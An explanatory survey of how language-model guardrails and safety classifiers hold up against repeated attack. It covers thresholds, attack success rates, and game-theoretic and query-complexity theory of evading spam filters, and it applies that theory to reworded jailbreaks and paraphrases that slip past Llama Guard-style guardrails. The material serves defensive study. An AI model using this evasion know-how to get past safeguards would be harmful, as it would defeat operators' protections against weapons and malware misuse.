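# How Well Language Model Guardrails Withstand Repeated Attack

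## What guardrails do and why repeated attempts matter

A guardrail is a component that checks the text going into a language model, the text coming out, or both, and can block either. Companies that offer language models to the public use guardrails to keep people from getting help with, for instance, biological weapons or malware. They also use refusal training, which teaches the language model itself to decline harmful requests. Both protections sometimes fail, and an attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again. A guardrail that stops nearly every harmful request on the first attempt may therefore still fail against a persistent attacker. How soon it fails depends on how much time and money each new attempt takes and on what the attacker learns from it.

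### One request through a protected system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon. The query first reaches an input check, usually a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. If the classifier marks the query as harmful, the system blocks it and sends a stock reply. Otherwise the query goes to the main model, which may refuse because it was trained to refuse harmful requests. If the main model writes an answer, an output check examines it and can replace it with a refusal.

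In *SoK*, a survey of guardrail research, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) add a third position for a check, inside the main model while it is processing the query. They also note that an attacker must get the exchange past the guardrail and still get the main model to produce the harmful content. These two requirements conflict. A heavy disguise that gets a request past the input check may also confuse the main model, while an answer plain enough to be useful is easier for an output check to recognise.

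Running a second model on every query is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, find that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to computing costs. Operators therefore often run a cheaper check first and a more expensive one only when needed. In Constitutional Classifiers++, from Claude's developer Anthropic, the first check sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar system in which small, fast classifiers pick out content on topics such as biology, and a slower reasoning model then compares it with a written policy. That reasoning model is part of the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Cunningham and colleagues note that if an attacker gets a query past the first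 check, the stronger one never examines it.

Developers who do not want to build a guardrail can download one, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or IBM's Granite Guardian. *PGuard* (2026) introduces a new guardrail and compares it with others, including Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of another downloadable guardrail, from Alibaba's Qwen team. One judges a whole prompt or response, while the other scores an answer piece by piece as the main model writes it, so that the system can cut the answer off midway.

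### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers give each text a score, say between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance that the text is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags everything that scores above it. This holds even for a guardrail like Llama Guard, whose output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for local languages, uses the probability that the model assigns to that first word as a score with an adjustable threshold.

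The table shows what moving the threshold does. The counts are invented, for a day on which 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful queries arrive.

| Threshold | Harmful queries flagged | Harmful queries missed | Harmless queries flagged (false positives) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 4,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 11 more harmful queries but blocks 3,500 more harmless ones. Even at 0.5, where the false positive rate is only half a percent, more than five in six flagged queries are harmless, because harmless queries are so much more common. Very low false positive rates therefore matter in practice, and Cunningham and colleagues compare classifiers at rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low end more weight.

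No choice of threshold is neutral. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports results under two rules. The first picks the threshold that maximises the share of harmful examples flagged plus the share of harmless examples passed. Applied to the invented counts, it would pick 0.2, which blocks 4,000 harmless queries, because it weights the two shares equally however rare harm is. The second sets the threshold by the lowest score of any known harmful example, so it catches all the known examples but guarantees nothing about those not yet collected. Qwen3Guard offers a coarser choice through a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

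A strict threshold can also serve as a buffer against attackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to block many requests that are probably benign, a zone it calls a safety margin. An attacker who finds a wording that scores slightly lower may then gain access only to requests inside the margin, not to the dangerous ones beyond it. The strict threshold also means that ordinary users run into more refusals during routine coding.

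A threshold is also tailored to the examples used to choose it. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), harmful prompts from AdvBench, a widely used test set, scored much higher on average than the unsafe prompts in another set, XSTest. A threshold that works very well on AdvBench may therefore let through many of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Attackers who reword their requests deliberately produce text unlike the test set, so this weakness normally applies to their prompts.

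### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a protected system to give an answer its operator wants to withhold. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. For someone who attacks repeatedly, the difference is mainly in effort. A universal jailbreak may take a long search to find, but the attacker can then reuse it for every later question in that class, while a narrow one leaves them to start again. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it expects that some jailbreaks will always exist and tries to make them either narrow or very expensive to produce.

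No test can cover every request in a class, so testers use a short list. To meet the standard in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an attack had to make the model answer all eight target queries in as much detail as an undefended model would.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate is calculated over requests rather than individual attempts. If a tester tries 50 requests 100 times each, and 25 of the requests succeed exactly once, the ASR is 50%, although only 25 of 5,000 attempts worked. Wang and colleagues, however, define ASR as a proportion of attempts. The notation ASR@N, meaning the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds,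 removes some of the confusion.

An attack's measured success rate can also depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one family of attacks on three open models in several ways. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0% when they counted every answer that contained no refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes on one of the models were only translations of the request. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of any formal definition of a harmful answer. They add that a guardrail that used the tester's own judge as its filter would look perfectly safe, because it would block every answer the judge would count as a success.

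### Four quantities that describe a repeated attack

An input check usually gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker whose request is flagged must reword it. Rewording takes effort and may make the answer worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic found that some jailbreaking approaches cut a model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied with the approach, so an attacker may be able to find one that reduces the score less. Research on image classifiers mostly capped how far an attacker could change each picture, but Rando and colleagues observe that work on language models almost never sets such a cap. Any rewording is allowed, so the attacker is limited only by the effort it takes and the harm it does to the answer.

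The query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make before money, time or account closure ends the attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) calculates that attacking a commercial filter for indecent images with a million queries would cost $2,400, at $2.40 per thousand.

Attackers use the feedback from each query to plan the next one. A numerical score is the most useful kind, since it shows whether the last change helped even when the system still blocks the request. A written refusal is less useful, though its wording may reveal whether the guardrail or the main model stopped the query. A bare "blocked" or "allowed" gives the attacker the least information. Ilyas and colleagues tested the effect of limited feedback on attacks against image classifiers. Their attack needed a median of 11,550 queries when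 it could see the probabilities of all labels, 49,624 when it could see only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million when it could see only the top label. Those numbers will not carry over to text, but attackers should still need more queries when each response gives them less information. Operators cannot withhold all feedback, however. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to another model. This is fair to honest users, but it also lets attackers know that the classifier blocked their request.

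The penalty for being flagged is the remaining quantity. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers had been wrong to count all queries alike, because a flagged query can lead to throttling, suspension or a ban. They write the attacker's total cost as

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × penalty).

An attacker who sends 1,000 queries at one cent each spends $10 if there is no penalty for being flagged. If the classifier flags half of the queries and each flag costs the attacker $5 in lost accounts and delay, the attack costs $2,510. The attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues examined, again on image classifiers, had at least half of their queries flagged. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders.

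The threshold limits how severe the penalty for a flagged query can be. In the middle row of the table, 500 of the 585 flagged queries are harmless, so an operator who closed accounts at the first flag would mostly be closing those of innocent people. A harsher penalty needs better evidence. Operators can get it from batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone. Attackers can also replace a closed account with a new one, so a ban makes an attack harder but doesn't necessarily end it.

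### One try and a thousand tries

A test that sends each harmful request once reveals little about how guardrails hold up under repeated attempts. Imagine two systems that both have an ASR of 1% on a single try. In the first, one request in every hundred always gets through and the rest never do. In the second, every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try. After a thousand tries per request, the first system still has an ASR of 1%, while in the second nearly every request has succeeded at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Llama 2 chat models. As they made the models' output more random, the single-try ASR stayed near 20% at most settings, but the ASR over 49 tries climbed.

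Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Their language-model judge found that none succeeded on one try, but half succeeded at least once when each was sent 100 times unchanged. An informal manual check put that share at about 42%. The model was small and old and had no guardrail, so the result concerns refusal training. An input check that flags a text once will normally flag it all 100 times, but that only protects against an attacker who never rewords the request. An adaptive attacker can use the result of each query to choose the next wording, and may get through sooner than blind repetition would suggest.

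Published attack success rates (ASRs) often appear without the number of tries. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, so two rates printed side by side can come from attacks with very different budgets. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends that testers fix a series of budgets in advance and report the ASR at each, because a tester who chooses the budget afterwards can pick the one that makes the result look best.

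## Theory of the cheapest change that evades a known classifier

Each way of rewording a flagged request has a modification cost for the attacker. The lowest cost of evading the classifier is easiest to calculate when the attacker knows exactly how it scores every text, and spam-filtering researchers worked out this case first. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled filtering as a game in which a spammer edits messages to get them past a filter and the filter's designer adjusts it in response. By then, spammers were adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation, and they found new tricks whenever designers repaired their filters.

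### What each side stands to gain

The two players are called Classifier and Adversary. Each email is represented as a list of features, x, such as whether each word in a vocabulary is present. Adversary can change a malicious email x into another version, x′, but cannot change innocent mail. Classifier gains from each correct decision, loses from each mistake, and may also have to pay to measure a feature. Measuring a feature costs almost nothing for email, but in counter-terrorism, another use that Dalvi and colleagues had in mind, it can take many staff and expensive equipment.

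Adversary weighs a gain against a cost. The gain is the difference between what a malicious email is worth if it gets through and what it is worth if the filter stops it. The cost, W(x, x′), is the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. Adversary looks for the cheapest version that the filter will pass, and sends it only if

W(x, x′) < gain from getting through.

If even the cheapest version costs more than that, Adversary sends the original and the filter stops it. The cost can be lost effectiveness rather than money. A spammer, for example, will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

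The usual solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists, and that a computer can find it efficiently, when every change from one email to another either costs one unit or is impossible. In general, the calculation is infeasible because the number of possible classifiers grows too quickly as features are added. They therefore let the players move in turn. Classifier trains on untouched mail, Adversary finds the best attack on that filter, and Classifier then finds the best reply. Throughout, each side knows the other's costs and gains, and Adversary also knows the trained filter.

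### The cheapest set of edits

The filter in this work is naive Bayes, which was then the standard method for filtering spam. It gives each feature a weight, the logarithm of how much more often that feature occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Because naive Bayes treats the features as independent, an email's score is the sum of these weights plus a constant for how common spam is overall.

The threshold follows from Classifier's gains and losses. Suppose a correct decision gains 1 point, a missed spam message loses 1, and a blocked legitimate email loses 10. Classifier should then flag a message when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85%. If a blocked legitimate email loses 1,000 points instead, the required probability rises to 99.8%.

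A spam message's gap is the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. The spammer wants the lowest-cost set of edits that lowers the score by at least the gap, with at most one new value for each feature. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone picks items of different weights and values for a bag of limited capacity.

Suppose a message scores 2.0 above the threshold and the spammer has three possible edits. Edit A lowers the score by 1.5 at a cost of 2, B lowers it by 1.0 at a cost of 1, and C lowers it by 0.8 at a cost of 1.5. No single edit is enough, and B and C together lower the score by only 1.8. A and C lower it by 2.3 at a cost of 3.5, while A and B lower it by 2.5 at a cost of 3, so A and B are the cheapest evasion. If the message scores 2.6 above the threshold, A and B are not enough, and the spammer needs all three edits at a cost of 4.5. A spammer who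 gains 4 from getting through would attack in the first case and give up in the second. The table shows the cheapest set of edits for each distance above the threshold.

| Gap | Cheapest successful edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.0 | B | 1 |
| Above 1.0, up to 1.5 | A | 2 |
| Above 1.5, up to 1.8 | B and C | 2.5 |
| Above 1.8, up to 2.5 | A and B | 3 |
| Above 2.5, up to 3.3 | A, B and C | 4.5 |
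| Above 3.3 | None | – |

The minimum effort needed to evade the classifier rises in jumps as the gap widens. Widening the gap from 2.0 to 2.4 doesn't help the defender, but widening it from 2.5 to 2.6 deters every attacker who would gain between 3 and 4.5 from evasion. An operator can widen every gap at once by lowering the threshold, as Anthropic did with its safety margin on Fable 5.

Choosing the edits that lower the score most per unit of cost doesn't always give the lowest total cost. B ranks first by this measure and A second, so at a gap of 1.7 a spammer following that rule would choose B and A at a cost of 3, when B and C would close the gap at a cost of 2.5. The exact problem is NP-hard, so solving it can become extremely slow as the number of possible edits grows. Dalvi and colleagues avoid this by rounding the score reductions to whole units and recording the lowest-cost way to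 reach each total, one feature at a time. The running time then grows roughly in line with the size of the gap and the number of possible edits, and finer rounding brings the answer as close to exact as desired.

They also give a quick test for cases where evasion can't be profitable. In the example, no edit lowers the score by more than 1.0 per unit of cost, so closing a gap of 2.6 costs at least 2.6. That is more than the spammer's gain of 2, so there is no need to search.

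### Adjusting the filter to the attack

A designer who knows how the spammer will edit each message can adjust the filter to account for those edits. For each incoming email, the adjusted filter estimates how likely spam is to arrive in exactly that form. It adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages whose easiest disguise is this email, and includes the email's own probability as spam only if the spammer would have had no reason to change it. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

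This adjustment also helps innocent senders. If an email looks like spam but a spammer could easily have disguised it, the email is probably legitimate, because a rational spammer would have disguised it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 for each message that got through. In one scenario the spammer could add words and lost 1 for each, and in another the spammer lost 0.1 for each added character. In a third the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and lost 1 for each replacement. The table shows the number of spam messages missed when Classifier lost 10 for each legitimate email it blocked.

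| Attack | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once the spammer could add 20 words, and the adjusted filter recovered almost all of that loss. In the two word-adding scenarios, the ordinary filter blocked two legitimate emails and the adjusted filter blocked none. Replacing words with synonyms fooled the ordinary filter slightly less often, but the adjusted filter recovered less of the loss. The last row is the most relevant to guardrails because, of the three scenarios, replacing words is the closest to rewording a request to a language model.

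These results overstate how well the adjusted filter performs, because the spammer was still attacking the old one. Dalvi and colleagues partly corrected this by running the game for many rounds, with the spammer fitting a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions each time. The adjusted filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but in the word-adding scenario the players never settled into fixed strategies. Words that spammers had used as padding came to look suspicious, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to them. The classifier's average utility alternated between two values.

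Another criticism concerns the assumption that each side knows the other's costs and gains, which Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, call unrealistic in security. They replace the known values with probability distributions that express the defender's uncertainty. Their filter simulates many possible attackers and weights each possible original message by how often those attackers would have turned it into the one received. They tested it on 4,601 emails, with a spammer who could add at most one word. It classified more than 90% of messages correctly and outperformed ordinary naive Bayes, even when naive Bayes was tested on unaltered mail. Its performance declined as the defender's uncertainty grew. The test favoured the filter because the simulated spammer's true costs and gains lay at the centre of the distributions the defender had assumed.

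### Swapping one feature for another

The worked example treats A, B and C as separate edits with fixed costs, but a spammer can often replace a suspicious word with another that serves the same purpose. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) showed that the usual cost measure doesn't account for such substitutions. Most earlier work counted the features that differ between the attacker's ideal message and the one sent, weighted by their importance. Replacing "money" with "cash" then counts as two changes, since one word disappears and another appears. Li and Vorobeychik instead group interchangeable features into equivalence classes and assign zero cost to swaps within a class.

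Substitution can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose edit A costs 2 because it deletes a word that helps to sell the product. If the spammer finds a synonym that the filter ignores, the same reduction of 1.5 might cost only 0.2. Closing the gap of 2.6 then costs 2.7 instead of 4.5, which is less than the spammer's gain of 4, so the spammer attacks. In Li and Vorobeychik's simulated attacks on filters for the Enron emails, a large public collection of company mail, substitution made evasion much less costly, and the saving grew with the size of the equivalence classes.

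Li and Vorobeychik also found, more surprisingly, that a spam filter tends to need more features to minimize its errors when an attacker is present. They trained four types of classifier on the Enron emails with between 5 and 1,000 features, and measured their errors with and without an attacker. Designers often keep only the features that best separate spam from legitimate mail, because a model with too many features can fit accidents of its training data. But if a filter scores "money" and ignores "cash", the spammer can replace the first word with the second. A designer who chooses features by testing on ordinary mail will therefore tend to keep too few.

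One remedy is to give the filter a single feature for each equivalence class, so that "money" and "cash" count as the same thing. This change often beat two established methods on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. A more general remedy treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and followers respond after seeing it. The designer, as leader, chooses the filter weights that minimise errors after every attacker has made its best response. The exact calculation is too large to solve, so Li and Vorobeychik group the attackers into 100 clusters and add possible attacks to the problem a few at a time. The resulting filters outperformed the alternatives on all three of their datasets, and they used more features when the attacker could make more queries.

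A Stackelberg filter accounts for attacks on itself, unlike the adjusted filter of Dalvi and colleagues. A later paper, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), offers a simpler method that works with any type of classifier. The designer trains a filter, searches for messages that evade it, adds them to the training data and trains again, until the search finds no new evasions. In the paper's experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. Li and Vorobeychik prove that when the process ends, it has minimised an upper bound on the errors that remain under attack. The guarantee covers the attacks that the designer's search can find, so it is weaker when the search misses effective ones.

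### Guardrails as games

Recent papers apply these games to language models. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies a fast first-stage guardrail that judges a prompt by its embedding, a list of numbers a model uses to represent a text. This linear filter multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results, much as naive Bayes adds up word weights. An attacker starts from an openly malicious prompt and shifts its embedding to evade the filter, incurring a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the distance moved.

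Zhu and Han call the problem "performative" because the choice of filter changes the prompts it receives. Retraining on the new prompts changes the attackers' behaviour again. A solution is a filter that is still the best choice given the prompts it provokes, so retraining does not change it. The designer collects fresh prompts after each update and needs no model of the attackers.

Zhu and Han offer a proof that such a solution exists, provided among other things that small changes to the filter cause only small changes in the mix of prompts. The proof relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also requires the set of best filters to be convex, but they do not verify this. They also prove that repeated retraining converges on a single solution if any change in the old filter leads to a smaller change in the best new one. In practice this means that attackers must respond only weakly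 to changes in the filter, which is a lot to assume about people who are trying to evade it. The spammers in the repeated game of 2004 responded strongly, and that game went back and forth without settling.

The guardrail example also contains an error in its equations. A prompt's margin measures how clearly it falls on the correct side of the filter, so an attacker should want to reduce it, but in the printed formula the attacker's shift increases it. For a malicious prompt with a margin of 0.5 and a shift of 0.7, the formula gives a new margin of 1.2, which makes the prompt easier to catch. A real evasion would lower the margin to −0.2 and get the prompt through. The general theorems do not depend on this formula. The evidence on guardrails comes from a simulation in which the filter and the malicious prompts settled into a stable state, but many attacks could still succeed in such a state.

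Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a whole conversation. At each turn the defender accepts, rejects or redirects a prompt, and the attacker sees the response before writing the next one. The attacker receives 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else, with no deduction for rewording, so it has no reason to give up while a jailbreak is still possible. Han and Zhu define their target equilibrium but prove no theorems about it.

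Han and Zhu's defence simulates likely follow-up attacks and blocks any prompt close in meaning to one that has already succeeded, whether in the conversation or in simulation. Against an automated attacker allowed 200 queries, it cut the average number of jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V3 from 79.0 to 39.4. With 100 queries, it cut the average from 36.0 to 23.4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama 3.1 70B. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence would rarely affect ordinary users, but they report no test on ordinary queries.

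Their definition of safety is also lenient, because they count a prompt's surroundings as secure when nearby rewordings have a low average success rate. If 1,000 rewordings have an average success rate of 1%, ten of them work, and a persistent attacker needs to find only one.

### How well the theory fits language

In the spam models, each edit takes its own amount of effort, and a thorough disguise takes more than a light one. Language models have largely removed that difference, because an attacker can ask one to rewrite an entire request about as easily as to change a few words. The attacker's effort then depends mainly on how many versions they try, and much less on how far each one departs from the original.

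Even paraphrases not designed as attacks can change a guardrail's decision. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to reword chatbot answers without changing their meaning, then tested the results on six guardrails from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. Depending on the guardrail, between 36% and 75% of the answers it confidently judged unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it judged safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently judged safe changed label. The high figures probably rest on few examples, since several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%. The experiment tested the model's answers, not attackers' prompts, and a deliberate search would presumably find more failures.

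Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guardrails to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores, which resembles using one feature for each equivalence class. The share of answers that changed label, averaged over confident and borderline answers, fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 35% to 7% for the smaller ShieldGemma. Accuracy on a standard test rose for five of the six guardrails and barely changed for the other. A designer cannot list every way of expressing a request, as they can the synonyms of "money", and the results were mixed on styles absent from the training, such as legal or Shakespearean English. On these styles, the larger Llama Guard changed its label less often for answers it had confidently judged unsafe, but more often for those it had confidently judged safe.

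The additive score does not carry over well to modern guardrails either. In naive Bayes, removing a word always lowers the score by the same amount, whatever else the message contains. In a modern guardrail, a word's effect depends on its context, so two edits that each lower the score may do nothing together, and an edit that seems useless alone may work in combination. The attacker can therefore no longer measure each edit separately and choose among them by solving a knapsack problem. Zhu and Han restore the simple sum by working with embeddings, but attackers cannot change an embedding directly and must find a text that has the right embedding and still conveys their request.

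Spammers only need to keep their messages readable to people, but a heavily disguised request may confuse the main model. The most important drawback of disguise for the attacker may therefore be a worse answer.

Dalvi and colleagues' rule can account for this if W includes the loss of usefulness. Suppose a full answer is worth 4 to an attacker, the necessary disguise preserves 40% of that value, and the effort of rewriting costs 0.1. The attacker still gains 1.5, whereas the spammer in the worked example, who also stood to gain 4, gave up when the edits cost 4.5. But an answer's value need not fall in proportion to its quality, since instructions for a dangerous procedure may be worthless if one crucial step is wrong. Costs of this size also will not deter every attacker. Someone seeking a weapon, unlike a spammer who earns little from each message, may value a single answer far above the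 cost of any rewording.

Defence can look hopeless when an analysis ignores how useful the unblocked answers are. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a defender who must divide a fixed amount of effort among all the ways of disguising a request. Attackers can combine disguises, so the number of possible disguises grows much faster than any realistic amount of defensive effort, and in the limit the defender fails completely. The result assumes that every unblocked answer is equally useful and that work against one disguise gives no protection against another. Wu and colleagues note that usefulness may fall as disguises accumulate. In their experiment on GPT-3.5, the share of attempts that passed the filter with a helpful answer rose only from 45% with one disguise to 50% with two, although ten disguises can form 45 different pairs.

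The assumption that the attacker knows the classifier holds better for some guardrails than for others. Anyone can download Llama Guard or ShieldGemma and score as many rewordings as they like, so an attacker who knows that an operator uses one of them unmodified can prepare an evasion before sending the operator a single query. If the guardrail is private, the attacker has to learn how it behaves by sending queries, any of which may be flagged.

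## Theory of how many queries an attacker needs

An attacker who cannot inspect a guardrail can still send it texts and note which ones it flags. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many such queries it takes to find an evasion with a low penalty for modifying the message. Like Dalvi and colleagues, they assigned penalties to modifications, but they did not assume that the attacker knows the classifier. Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses and the penalty for each change, and starts with one message that the classifier flags and one that it allows.

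### Searching for the cheapest allowed message

A membership query submits one message and reveals only whether the classifier flags it. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any message that the classifier allows:

MAC = min a(x), over all messages x that the classifier allows,

where a(x) is what the attacker loses by sending x instead of the ideal message. Lowd and Meek call the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable if some method always finds a message at the minimal cost with a polynomial number of queries. That means the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. If the family is only ACRE k-learnable, the method finds a message that costs at most k times the minimum.

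Their main results concern linear classifiers, which, like naive Bayes, add up weighted features. When the features can take any numerical value and each unit of change carries a fixed penalty, an attacker can get the total penalty within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero, using a polynomial number of queries.

The proof relies on the fact that the evasion with the smallest penalty for the attacker changes a single feature. Suppose a message scores 6 above the threshold. One unit of feature A lowers the score by 4 and carries a penalty of 2, while one unit of feature B lowers it by 3 and carries a penalty of 1. Using A alone gives a total penalty of 3, and using B alone gives 2. Any mixture gives more than 2, because B lowers the score more per unit of penalty. The attacker therefore needs to find only the feature with the best ratio of score reduction to penalty. They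 first turn the flagged message into an allowed one a feature at a time until the decision flips, which puts the message near the boundary. They then measure how far each feature must move to flip the decision again, and a feature that needs a quarter as much movement as another has four times its weight.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, make the problem harder because the attacker can't push one feature as far as they like. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Suppose a filter gives three words weights of 3, 5 and 9, and a fourth word a weight of 0.5. If the threshold is 12, the fourth word matters, since 3 + 9 is exactly 12 and the extra 0.5 pushes the message over the threshold. If the threshold is 11, the fourth word never changes the decision,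 because no combination of the other weights adds up to 11. Checking for such a combination means solving the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

If every changed word counts equally, an attacker who doesn't know which features matter can use polynomially many queries to find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from the allowed message, undoes every unnecessary change, and then tries to replace two changes with one. It stops when neither step helps.

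Suppose it stopped at seven changes although three would do. The best of those three must supply at least a third of the required drop in score. No six of the seven changes are enough, or the method would already have removed the seventh. Six changes make three pairs, so at least one pair supplies less than a third of the drop. Replacing that pair with the best of the three changes would keep the message allowed and save one change, so the method would not have stopped. (The full proof also covers changes that appear in both sets.)

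No such guarantee exists for classifiers in general. Lowd and Meek consider one that allows only two messages. If the attacker starts with the one less useful to them, each failed query rules out only one candidate for the other, and 30 yes-or-no features give more than a billion candidates. This classifier is hard to search because it blocks nearly everything, which also makes it useless as a guardrail for a public chatbot.

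### Query counts against real spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested the two-for-one method on two linear classifiers, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features, and set them to block 10% of legitimate mail, a very strict threshold. A simulated spammer made 1,000 attempts against each filter with each of three word lists, adding words from the list to a message or removing them.

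| Filter | Words the spammer could change | Median queries | Most queries | Median cost relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 1.14 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 656,000 | 1.11 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 755,000 | 1.12 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 119,000 | 646,000 | 1.17 |
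| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 10,000 | 95,000 | 1.11 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 9,000 | 78,000 | 1.16 |

The evasions never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words, although the theorem allows twice the minimum. Shorter word lists cut the number of queries by about 90% but required more changes to the message. Against naive Bayes, the median number of changed words rose from 23 with the dictionary to 34 with the common words. The maximum entropy filter could be evaded with fewer changes because more of its features had large weights.

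These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a word that flipped the decision, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually get around this by starting from a different pair of messages. They designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

Ilyas and colleagues assumed a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for an image filter. At that price, 9,000 queries would cost about $22 and the longest search about $15,500. If half of the queries were flagged and each flagged query cost $5, as in the earlier example, the 9,000 queries would cost about $22,500.

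### Evasion without mapping the boundary

The method for continuous features reconstructs the classifier by estimating every weight. Attackers do not need to do this, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) and a longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). They studied classifiers whose flagged region or allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This family includes linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that allow everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

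Reconstructing a convex region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. But an attacker can leave most of the region's boundary unknown, because they need only one message whose cost is close to the minimum under every classifier consistent with the answers so far.

The search is simple when the flagged region is convex and costs add up across features. The messages within a given cost of the ideal one form a diamond, and each corner is a message that reaches the full cost by changing a single feature. Each feature can go up or down, so D features give 2D corners. If the classifier flags every corner, it must flag everything inside the diamond, because every point inside lies between corners. If it allows a corner, the attacker has found an evasion at that cost. Either way, the attacker learns from 2D queries whether evasion is possible at that cost,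 and can then try a higher or lower one.

The number of rounds, L, depends on how precise the attacker wants to be:

L = log₂ [log₂(highest possible cost / lowest possible cost) / log₂(1 + ε)], rounded up.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, the minimum cost is between 1 and 1,000, and the attacker wants to come within 10% of it. Then L is 7, and the search takes at most 2 × 1,000 × 7 = 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined search that needs on the order of L + √L × D queries.

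They prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, which is 1,000 in this example. With fewer queries than features, all the flagged queries lie in a flat slice of the space. A classifier whose flagged region is thick in every direction would give the same answers as one whose region is very thin outside the slice. Only the second can be evaded with a small change to the message, so the attacker can't know which message to choose.

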